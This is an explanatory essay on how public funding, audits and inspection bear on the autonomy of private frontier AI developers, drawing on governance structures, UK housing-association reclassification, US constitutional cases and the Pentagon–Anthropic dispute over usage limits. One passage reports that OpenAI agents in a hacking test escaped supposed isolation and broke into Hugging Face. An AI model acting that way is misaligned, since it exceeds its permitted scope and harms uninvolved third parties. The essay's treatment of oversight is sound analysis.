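# Public funding and audit of private AI developers, and the autonomy they keep

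## What are privately governed AI developers, and what could public oversight cost them?

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. The leading American ones are privately governed, which means that owners, directors or trustees control them and no public body appoints those people. Governments may want to fund these companies, as customers or as backers. They may also want to inspect them, because failures in a developer's systems can harm people who never dealt with it. Either step may reduce a company's organisational autonomy, meaning its power to make its own decisions. A company can lose that power in one area and keep it in others, so the effect depends on which decisions are at stake and who makes them today.

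### Who controls a frontier developer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most elaborate arrangement. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it, and it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after a share sale that raised $81.3 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). It is a public benefit corporation, a form under Delaware law whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference from an ordinary corporation with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, they would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing so high a price, whereas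 directors of a public benefit corporation could have given that objection some weight.

Two further bodies oversee Anthropic's management. The five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust together vote a single special share that carries no right to profits. The seven founders, through Founder LLC, vote another single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Buyers of ordinary stock split the remaining 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

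Accounts differ on how firmly the trust controls the seven-seat board. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) counts four seats for the trust and, in effect, three for the founders. In La Nación's more detailed account, the trust elects three directors outright and nominates a seventh, whose vote could break a tie. The trust needs that seat for a majority but cannot fill it alone, because the board's nominating committee must consent to the person's appointment or removal. The founders will probably control the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic has already used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, the co-founder Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

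Trustees who disagree with management have few ways to act. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would have to remove directors instead, and Gadinis doubts that they could remove a majority. Founders and shareholders can also dissolve the trust if all seven founders approve, along with a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights.

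OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2025 also turned its business into a public benefit corporation, on conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, figures that may predate the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026. Although Microsoft's stake is slightly larger, the Foundation appoints the board. In July OpenAI named two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected the appointments with a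 possible listing in 2027. OpenAI had filed preliminary listing papers in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it had delayed those plans.

A board with the formal right to choose a company's leader can still fail to make its choice stick. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, when its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, then campaigned for his return. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he was chief executive again five days later, and that two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. Anthropic's general counsel spent that weekend assuring investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there, a claim nobody has yet tested.

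Google and Meta are ordinary listed corporations, and their AI laboratories are divisions of businesses that earn most of their money from advertising. No trust or foundation elects their boards. Their founders still dominate, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google's parent, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta have long held shares with extra votes. An ordinary company has no legal commitment to a mission other than profit. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto was not legally binding. At Meta, activist shareholders spent years trying to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

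None of the three forms gives the public a vote. They differ in what restrains the people in charge, and those people or their predecessors designed most of the restraints.

### Why outsiders have a stake

Private governance is harder to justify for frontier AI developers than for most software companies, because their failures can hurt people who are neither customers nor investors and who cannot check the evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders bear the risks of systems they have little ability to scrutinise or contest. Most outside assessments relied on public information and public products. Developers that granted deeper access usually did so under private contracts and could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

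Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years and now runs an institute that advocates for audits, said in January 2026 that developers "kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Developers have since agreed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its staff and records. But his description still fits the incident that did most to bring the subject to public attention.

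In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and OpenAI held the data on the agents' reasoning that investigators needed to explain the attack. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

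### Which decisions make up a developer's autonomy

A public body might want to influence five kinds of decision at an AI developer. The developer settles its mission and writes it into a charter. The founders, trustees and shareholders who hold the votes choose its leaders. The developer sets a research agenda. For example, Altman has named an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three big goals, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts*. The developer also limits how customers may use its models, and it runs the business from day to day, which includes deciding when to release a new model.

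A government can influence one part of how a developer is run without affecting the rest. A grant for medical research influences the research agenda but doesn't change the charter. A rule that developers must report serious incidents adds to their daily work but doesn't affect who sits on the board.

Some of these decisions form an organisation's core identity. They are the decisions about its mission, its leaders, and the values and limits it sets for its work. If a ministry appointed the directors, a developer could become a different institution even if it kept its engineers, offices and products. Following an order to keep better logs, or to hold back a model for two months, takes time and money, but the same people go on pursuing the same purpose. On this view, the research agenda and daily operations lie outside the core.

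People dispute where the boundary lies, with reason. In 2026, Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over agreements on military use. A developer may see refusing to serve some military purpose as an expression of its values, while a defence ministry may see a supplier trying to make policy through a sales contract. Even release dates, which look like the most operational matter of all, can be disputed. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described to NPR how founders and employees might one day unite against Anthropic's trustees over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests. Amodei has also made timing a matter of principle, promising on the day of the listing that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems are safe. Anthropic's research agenda is also hard to separate from its mission, because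 its founders left OpenAI to give safety more weight.

Developers have an incentive to describe whatever they would rather not change as part of their identity, and their missions are broad enough to allow it. Experts told La Nación that Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, also wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would reconsider some of their limits on what their models will answer as less restrictive Chinese models compete with them. A company that would relax a limit to keep its customers has a weaker claim that the limit is beyond the reach of government.

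### Paying, testing and inspecting

Public involvement also takes several forms, which people commonly treat as one. Funding means that a public body provides money or takes on a financial risk. *OpenAI files for IPO, the latest in a stream of possible* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that the US government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centres, a remark she later walked back. Such a backstop would have been funding even if the government never paid anything, because the government would have taken on the risk.

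An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access for such tests. An audit is a broader check, in which an independent auditor uses non-public information to compare an organisation's claims or practices with a stated standard. Accountants audit listed companies' financial records in this way, and Brundage and colleagues want similar audits of AI developers' safety and security claims. They insist that auditors examine the whole organisation, since a model can cause harm before the company releases it to anyone.

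In an inspection, a public authority or its delegate examines a company, usually with legal authority. For example, a bank examiner may require a lender to produce its loan files. Regulation sets binding rules for a whole class of companies or products. Under the EU AI Act, once its provisions on high-risk uses apply, an AI system that helps decide who gets a loan must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market.

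The same work can fall into different categories depending on the authority of whoever does it. Times Leader's *Anthropic's IPO launch filled with contradictions* reports that METR, a nonprofit, recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Anthropic had championed the idea of such outside evaluators. If a state official had demanded the same records under a statute, the company would have faced an inspection and had much less say over the terms.

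### What money and scrutiny each put at risk

Public money threatens autonomy by creating dependence. A developer that has hired staff and ordered chips in the expectation of a government payment will find it hard to refuse the government's next request, even if the contract gives it no say. Private money had a similar effect at OpenAI in 2023. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it was the company's main investor, and its pressure helped to reverse the board's decision to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The parallel is loose, because OpenAI's staff were also pressing for his return and Microsoft might have failed without them.

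The danger depends on how much of a developer's budget the public supplies. Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and it raised a further $26 billion in a private placement alongside its share sale. A research grant of a few million dollars would hardly influence a company of that size. A state guarantee for most of a developer's data centres might, because lenders would come to rely on it and the government could threaten to withdraw it.

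A developer can come under scrutiny without depending on public funding. The first effect is that inspectors and auditors learn things the developer would rather keep private, sometimes for good reason. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. Among other safeguards, they suggest that only part of an audit team should see certain material, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. A finding that stays within those limits can still harm the developer if it worries customers or lowers the share price. The larger threat is that a public inspector with the necessary powers may then order the company to change a practice or withhold a model. A private auditor cannot give such orders, although Brundage expects that insurers, investors and large customers may come to demand audits, which would give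 the findings some force.

A government can make an audit a condition of buying a developer's products, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The company may then open its records because it needs the contract, even if no law requires it to.

Developers are also not fully independent to begin with. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, and Tallarita expects investors to exert pressure when a safety decision reduces profits. Amodei has said that the company will bend to neither business nor political pressure, but it faces business pressure every trading day. Outside scrutiny could even help a board that wanted to delay a model, by giving it an independent finding to show impatient shareholders. Any loss of autonomy from oversight should therefore be measured against the influence that others already have over the company.

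Four questions help identify that change, whether the public body awards a research grant or runs a permanent inspectorate: who decides, who sees the evidence behind the decision, who pays for the developer's work and any check on it, and who can stop a decision once the developer has made it. Suppose that Anthropic is about to release a model. Its managers decide, under directors elected by the trust and the founders. The company holds the test results, investors and customers supply the money, and the board can call off the release. If a public inspector had access to the test results at public expense, that would change who sees the evidence and who pays. If the inspector could also hold the release, the government could block the company's decision but still could not make it. The charter, the trust and the founders' votes would stay the same.

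## When does a private body on public money count as part of the state?

Statisticians and judges have answered this question many times. Statisticians need to know whose debts to count as public. American judges need to know who must respect constitutional rights, because most of those rights restrain only governments. Neither group had AI developers in mind, but both have ruled on organisations that depended heavily on public money or worked under close supervision, and their rulings show which powers end a body's private status.

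### How the national accounts define control

Most countries compile their economic statistics under a shared rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The European Union has its own version, ESA 2010, which Britain also used in the years discussed here. Under both, statisticians assign each organisation as a whole to a single sector of the economy.

Under a United Nations draft of the SNA's 2025 edition, statisticians first ask whether the organisation sells most of its output at "economically significant" prices, which broadly means prices that influence how much it supplies and how much customers buy. If it does, it counts as a corporation, even if it is a nonprofit hospital that covers its costs from fees. A government-controlled corporation is a public corporation, and its debts are public debts. A government-controlled organisation that doesn't charge such prices belongs to the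 government sector itself.

Control means the ability to determine an organisation's general policy. Statisticians can't observe that ability directly, so they look for indicators. *The government accounts*, the chapter on public bodies in the European Commission's ESA 2010, lists five for nonprofits: who appoints the officers, what the founding statute and similar instruments require, what contracts require, how much of the money comes from government, and who bears the financial risk.

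If public bodies can appoint, approve, veto or remove a majority of an organisation's governing board, that alone gives them control of it. ESA 2010 adds together the rights of different public bodies, so two agencies with two seats each on a seven-member board would have control between them. A right to approve most of the directors is enough, even if the government chooses none of them. Rights over key personnel, such as the chief executive, the chair and the finance director, also count, since a few influential people may decide policy whatever the rest of the board thinks.

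Public money is weaker evidence. Being "mainly financed by government" was once a requirement for counting certain nonprofits as public. A United Nations paper for an earlier revision of the SNA proposed making it one indicator among several, and ESA 2010 treats it that way. Ordinary regulation, such as a food-safety law for restaurants, is weaker still. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, advised statisticians to disregard general regulations that apply to every organisation in the same line of work in *Control and economically significant prices* (2004), a note on the rules that preceded ESA 2010.

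### How English housing associations became public and then private again

Housing associations are mostly nonprofit landlords that build and let social housing. England has about 1,500 registered providers, which pay for new homes from their own surpluses, government grants and borrowing. Until 2015 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) counted them as private. It then reviewed them against ESA 2010 and a 2008 housing law. *Classification announcement* (ONS, 2015) explains its decision to reclassify them as public.

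The ONS began with the associations' regulator, the Homes and Communities Agency. Ministers could appoint and remove the agency's whole board and had a role in approving its funding, so the agency was part of central government and its powers were government powers. The ONS then found that each association was an organisation in its own right, with its own assets, debts and contracts and "sufficient decision making autonomy". It nevertheless concluded that the government controlled them all, because of five powers that the agency held under the 2008 Act:

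- to consent to sales of social housing, or attach conditions to them (sections 172–178);
- to direct how an association used the proceeds of those sales (sections 177–178);
- to consent to sales of housing by an association that had left the register (section 186);
- to consent to an association's voluntary winding-up, dissolution or restructuring (sections 160–166);
- to appoint managers and officers to an association (sections 151–157, 246–252, 261(3) and 269).

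The ONS counted all five as special regulation, and it also counted the power to install managers as control over key personnel. It did not list grants among its reasons or claim that the agency had used its powers to run any association's affairs. It based its assessment solely on the legislation, so how often officials used a power made no difference.

The associations were classed as public corporations because they charged economically significant rents. The ONS very roughly estimated that the change would add £60 billion to public sector net debt. In a written statement to Parliament, Greg Clark, the minister responsible, called it "purely a statistical change" and traced it to the previous government's 2008 Act (Clark, 2015). He was right that the associations had the same homes, tenants and lenders as before. But in September 2016, less than a year after his statement, ONS statisticians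 reviewed the older legislation and concluded that the associations had been public since July 1996, well before that Act.

A change in the statistics can still affect an organisation's freedom. Once its borrowing counts towards a figure that the finance ministry has promised to reduce, the ministry has a reason to limit that borrowing, even if it had no interest in the organisation before.

Ministers responded by giving up powers. Parliament reduced the regulation of social housing in the Housing and Planning Act 2016, and regulations made under that Act in 2017 limited the influence of local councils. Civil Service World's *ONS to reclassify housing associations as private sector bodies* (2017) reported that council officers could from then on hold no more than 24% of the seats on an association's board. The ONS sent the Treasury a provisional decision on 31 August but would not formally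 reassess the sector until the legislation had passed (ONS, 2017). The regulations completed their passage on 15 November, and the associations were classified as private again from 16 November. The regulator's letter to the associations' chairs, *ONS reclassification of the housing association sector* (Ashby, 2017), reported the ONS's finding that the regulations had removed "the last element of public sector control".

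By then more debt was involved. English associations owed £63.5bn at March 2017, according to Social Housing's *English housing associations and their £63.5bn of debt ‘provisionally’ reclassified*. The government took that sum off its books by changing who held which decision-making powers, without requiring the associations to repay a grant or a loan. The timing suggests that partial deregulation would not have been enough, since the 2016 Act did not bring the associations back into the private sector until the council regulations followed.

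A body's statistical classification does not settle its legal status. English courts decide separately whether a housing association is a public body for the purposes of public law and human rights. In a case against the Peabody housing association, the judge knew that the ONS had classed such associations as public but still treated the disputed transfer as private. Nearly Legal's *Re-classifying housing associations* (2017), a housing lawyers' commentary, criticised that ruling but doubted that classing the associations as private again would change much in court either.

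### A publicly funded school that remained private

American courts use the state action doctrine. The First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process restrain governments, so someone who invokes them against a private organisation must show that the state was responsible for the organisation's actions. The hardest test of whether public funding alone can show this was the US Supreme Court case *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982).

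The New Perspectives School in Brookline, Massachusetts, taught about 50 teenagers who had struggled in public high schools. Public bodies referred nearly all of them, and no family paid tuition. Public money covered at least 90% of the budget, and 99% in one year. A private board ran the school, and no public officials sat on it or chose its members.

In January 1977 the director, Kohn, dismissed a vocational counsellor named Rendell-Baker, who had supported students' demands for a larger role for a student-staff council. The following year five teachers called for Kohn's dismissal, wrote to a newspaper to criticise a ban on picketing, and announced they were forming a union. Kohn dismissed them the next day. All six sued, claiming the school had violated their rights to free speech and due process. Two federal trial judges, ruling nine days apart, disagreed on whether those rights applied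 to the school.

The Supreme Court decided by seven votes to two that they did not. It applied the rule from *Blum v. Yaretsky*, a nursing-home case, that a state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the state's own. The employees offered four reasons to attribute the dismissals to Massachusetts, and the Court rejected each.

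On funding, Chief Justice Burger compared the school with companies that build roads, dams or submarines for the government, whose acts remain private even if they have no other customer. On regulation, he accepted that the state had detailed rules on matters from record-keeping to student-teacher ratios, but none of them had compelled or even influenced the dismissals. The employees also argued that the school performed a public function. Burger replied that the function had to be one traditionally performed only by the state, and Massachusetts had only recently begun to educate such students. Finally, the employees pointed to a case in which a restaurant in a publicly owned car park had refused to serve Black customers. Burger distinguished that case because the public authority had profited from the discrimination through the restaurant's rent, whereas the school was simply a contractor.

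Justice White agreed with the result on the narrower ground that nobody claimed the dismissals followed from any state rule or policy.

Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, dissented. He accepted that neither heavy funding nor heavy regulation would be enough alone, but accused the majority of considering each factor separately instead of together. State guidelines covered almost everything the school did, down to food preparation, and Boston could inspect it at any time during business hours. The school existed to carry out a duty the law placed on the state, and it could not survive without the state's money. Marshall wrote that Massachusetts could therefore control it completely "simply by threatening to withdraw financial support".

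The majority asked who had made a particular decision, while Marshall asked how freely the school could make any decision. His approach fits the school's position better, but it is harder to apply because almost any large contractor would fear losing its main customer. Lawyers still debate the issue, and *State Action and Student Rights*, an essay that revisits the case, argues that private schools should count as state actors once they enrol students with disabilities whom public authorities have placed there.

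### A railway that Congress called private

Who appointed the directors mattered a great deal in the US Supreme Court's decision in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Michael Lebron, who made billboard displays about public issues, sued the passenger train company, better known as Amtrak, for rejecting one of his displays because it was political. A private company may turn down such a display, but a government must justify doing so under the First Amendment.

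The law that created Amtrak stated that it was not an agency of the US government. The Supreme Court nonetheless held, by eight votes to one, that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, and sent the case back to the lower courts. Justice Scalia's opinion relied on three facts together: Congress had created the corporation by a special law, it had done so to pursue governmental objectives, and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors.

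Congress's statement still settled some matters within Congress's control, such as whether federal laws on administrative procedure applied to Amtrak, but it could not determine citizens' constitutional rights. The US Supreme Court reasoned that otherwise a government could escape its obligations by setting up a corporation and calling it private. Twenty years later, the Court again treated Amtrak as a governmental body despite Congress's statement, in a dispute over performance standards that Amtrak had helped to write.

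*Lebron* held that Amtrak counts as part of the state for every decision that might infringe a citizen's constitutional rights. *Rendell-Baker* was narrower. It held only that the state was not responsible for six dismissals at a private school, and the school could have been a state actor if an official had ordered them.

### A hypothetical developer

Suppose that a frontier developer earns 60% of its revenue from public contracts. A law covering every frontier developer places a government inspector permanently in the company's offices, with the right to see records but not to give orders. The government appoints one of the company's seven directors, and private shareholders elect the other six. The answers below illustrate how the tests work and do not predict what a statistical office or a court would decide about a real company.

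Under the national accounts, the developer would probably remain a private corporation. It competes with other developers for public contracts and also sells to private customers, so its prices look economically significant. One director in seven is far from a majority. The 60% shows dependence, but it gives the government no right to set company policy. The inspector is there under a rule that applies to the whole industry, which would not count as government control under Eurostat's advice.

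An American court would probably reach the same answer. No special law created the company, and the government cannot appoint most of its board, so *Lebron* doesn't apply. The school in *Rendell-Baker* depended far more on public money, yet its dismissals were private acts, so the company's dismissal of a researcher who criticised it would be one too. Marshall's approach would make the case closer because of the inspector and the director, though the company would not be carrying out a duty that the law places on the state.

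Small changes in the government's powers over the developer would matter more than large changes in the public share of its revenue. If the government could veto candidates for four of the seven seats, perhaps on security grounds, the developer would meet the sufficient condition in ESA 2010 even if the government never used the veto. If the law let the inspector block a merger, forbid the sale of data centres and install new managers in that one company, the developer would resemble a housing association in 2015. If the public share of revenue rose from 60% to 90% but the government gained no new powers, the developer would still be closer to the Massachusetts school.

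The two tests could give different results in a temporary rescue. If the government lent the developer money and appointed four directors for two years, the developer would be a public corporation under ESA 2010 as long as those directors formed a majority. In an American court, *Lebron* would be a poor fit, because the government's authority over the board would be temporary and the developer was founded privately.

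A private AI developer can refuse to let its models write political advertisements, just as a private billboard owner could have refused Lebron's display. If a court counted the developer as part of the government, customers could challenge that refusal under the First Amendment. A developer that wants to keep its own limits on how people use its models therefore has a reason to resist a government majority on its board, even a friendly one, and any government shareholding large enough to elect that majority.

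### Private in law, dependent in practice

Both tests depend on identifiable powers or orders, so they can miss pressure applied without an order. Suppose an official hints to the hypothetical developer that a contract worth a third of its revenue will go elsewhere unless it relaxes a limit on military use, and the directors vote to relax the limit. Statisticians would see the same board and the same legal powers as before. American law recognizes that covert encouragement can make a private choice the state's, but someone would have to bring a case and prove that the hint did so.

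The record in *Rendell-Baker* contains a small example of such leverage. The state committee that funded the counsellor's post asked the school to explain her dismissal in writing. It also warned that it would refuse to approve a successor if the school broke its promise to let a grievance committee hear her complaint. The school supplied the explanation, although the courts found no evidence that the state committee had authority to take either step.

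For housing associations, too, private status left important decisions with the government. On the day they returned to the private sector, the law firm Bevan Brittan welcomed the change in *Housing associations return to the private sector* (2017) but pointed out that the government still controlled their rents. Rent is a landlord's main source of income. An AI developer could likewise keep its charter, directors and private status while a public customer or regulator decided how much it could earn.

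## What may a government demand in return for grants, contracts and computing time?

Governments usually attach conditions when they fund private developers. A funding condition is anything a recipient must do, or not do, to receive public money or a public contract. Many conditions cover only the work the government is paying for. American courts are more suspicious of conditions that extend to the rest of the recipient's business, because those can affect its values and leadership.

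### What funders have asked of AI developers

A research grant influences a developer's research agenda most directly, since the funder pays for a project it has approved. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation awarded $75 million to Ai2, a nonprofit developer in Seattle, to build AI models for scientists, and the chipmaker Nvidia added support worth $77 million. Ai2 promised to make the models fully open by publishing their training data and code as well as the finished models. It already released its models this way, so the award supported its existing practice. A company that keeps its models secret for commercial or safety reasons would have had to change its release policy, at least for this project.

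Some governments help with computing instead, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. In December 2024 Canada promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that makes language models for businesses, to buy computing capacity at a new Canadian data centre due to open in 2025. This condition on spending influenced where Cohere trained its models, but the company still decided what to train. In August 2025 the government also signed a memorandum with Cohere on using its tools in the public service, which made the government a prospective customer as well as a funder.

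Britain and the European Union give developers time on publicly funded computers. Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer at the University of Bristol, opened fully in July 2025, and researchers apply for time on it by describing their project. In the EU, four companies that won a competition in 2024 shared €1 million and 8 million hours of chip time. Each had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and either release it under an open licence, at least for non-commercial use, or publish its findings. One winner, the Latvian company Tilde, released its model in September 2025. Conditions like these affect what a company researches and how it releases its model, but they give the public body no say over the company's owners or directors. Small developers may still depend on the next allocation, because they are less able than large ones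 to buy their own chips.

Purchase contracts are more likely to affect the limits a developer sets on use, because the customer wants to decide how to use the product. In June and July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's was to run for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

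A contract can also specify how a model must behave. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, which the order called truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A vendor that broke the resulting contract terms could have to pay for the removal of its model. The order applied only to models that agencies bought, but a developer that sells one model to everybody may find it cheaper to change that model for all its customers than to maintain a second version for the government.

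### The guarantee OpenAI said it did not want

A loan guarantee lets a company pay less interest and borrow more against the same assets, because lenders know taxpayers will cover their losses. By November 2025 OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years and had annual revenue of roughly $20 billion, so cheaper borrowing would have been worth a great deal to it.

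The day after Sarah Friar suggested a federal "backstop" for that spending, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI at the time, replied that there would be no federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that it had discussed them only for chip factories in the United States.

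Critics pointed to OpenAI's 27 October letter to the White House. In it, OpenAI asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers, and to offer grants, loans or guarantees to manufacturers of equipment the industry needed. The letter is consistent with Altman's statement on a narrow reading, since the guarantees would have gone to suppliers, but OpenAI would still have gained from cheaper equipment.

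No guarantee followed, so nobody had to negotiate its terms, but they might have resembled those of the Chrysler rescue. When Congress authorised $1.5 billion of loan guarantees for the carmaker in 1979, it required the company to submit its operating and financing plans to a board chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The government also received rights to buy shares. Similar terms at an AI developer would affect its daily operations and could affect its research agenda, because officials who review spending on computing will want to know what the computing is for. A tax credit open to every qualifying company would involve much less supervision.

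Public credit can also help a developer without binding it. In November 2025 the US Department of Energy lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity for 20 years. Constellation has to meet the terms of the loan, but the loan gives the government no say over Microsoft's AI.

### Where American courts draw the line

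The US Supreme Court set out the funder's rights in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). Since 1970 Congress had paid clinics to provide family planning, but it barred them from using the money in programmes where abortion was a method of family planning. In 1988 the health department also prohibited staff on funded projects from advising patients about abortion or referring them for one, and required clinics to keep those projects physically and financially separate from any abortion work.

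Doctors and clinics argued that the rules violated their freedom of speech. The Court upheld the rules by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a government may pay for one activity without paying for its alternative, and that doctors and clinics could still say what they liked outside the funded project.

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that private organisations receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Congress had also barred them from spending the money on promoting the legalisation of prostitution. Several groups challenged the required policy because they feared it would alienate sex workers they needed to reach and force them to censor what they said with private money.

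The Court struck down the policy requirement by six votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a recipient cannot profess a belief when it spends the government's money and then contradict it when it spends its own, so the condition necessarily controlled speech outside the programme. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that the government may choose partners who share its aims and that the requirement was only a way of identifying them. Roberts acknowledged that it is often unclear whether a condition defines the programme or controls speech outside it, partly because a government can define its programme broadly enough to include almost anything.

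Suppose a government pays a developer to build a tutoring model for schools. Under *Rust* it could probably require the model to avoid party politics and the company to publish the results, but it probably could not require the company to declare that AI needs no regulation, because the company would have to hold that position in all its work. Requiring the company to drop a limit on use for every customer would also reach beyond the programme, though a court would first have to decide whether the limit was protected speech. Many decisions that matter to a developer, such as how long to test a model or which records to keep, may not be speech, and these cases offer them little protection.

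The distinction is also harder to apply to software than to clinics. A clinic can open a second office with separate staff and accounts, but a developer that trained one model for everyone would have to train or adapt another to avoid applying the government's conditions to its other customers. Anthropic had already done something similar with Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users.

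### Pressure without a written condition

An official might skip the formal condition and pressure the companies a target relies on. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun-rights group, accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of doing this after a school shooting in Florida. According to the NRA, Vullo told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups.

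The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise an organisation and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their power to coerce others into punishing its speech. The ruling is relevant to AI developers because they depend on cloud companies, banks and large corporate customers. It may be less useful to developers seeking damages. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was personally immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time of her alleged threats.

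The government pressured Harvard openly and through many grants at once. In April 2025 the Trump administration sent the university a list of demands, which it said were a response to antisemitism on campus. It told Harvard to change its governance, hiring and admissions, and to hire an outside party to audit its students and staff for diversity of viewpoint. Harvard refused, and the administration froze about $2.2 billion in grants. Most of the money paid for research, including medical research, unrelated to the demands.

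Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in September 2025. She found that the government had retaliated against the university for protected speech, imposed unconstitutional conditions, and skipped the procedures that Congress requires before an agency withdraws money over discrimination. She set aside the freeze and the terminations that followed, and the government appealed in December 2025.

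Harvard's case shows that a government can use grants for separate projects to control a whole institution. No single grant gave officials authority over Harvard's governance, but their demands still extended to the university's core identity because they threatened to withdraw all the grants together. Harvard could afford to sue and wait almost five months for a ruling. A developer that needed its next payment to keep training a model might have given in.

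### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each demanded

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for defence customers was looser than its commercial one, and allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select and attack targets without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits for defence users existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the department used its models. The department had nevertheless granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

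The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

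Dario Amodei gave practical reasons for the prohibitions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law did not account for how much AI could do with information about Americans. Anthropic also defended its core identity, in the sense used earlier, when it told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

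Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law gives the president powers over private production for national defence.

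Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not a private company, made military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The designation and two lawsuits

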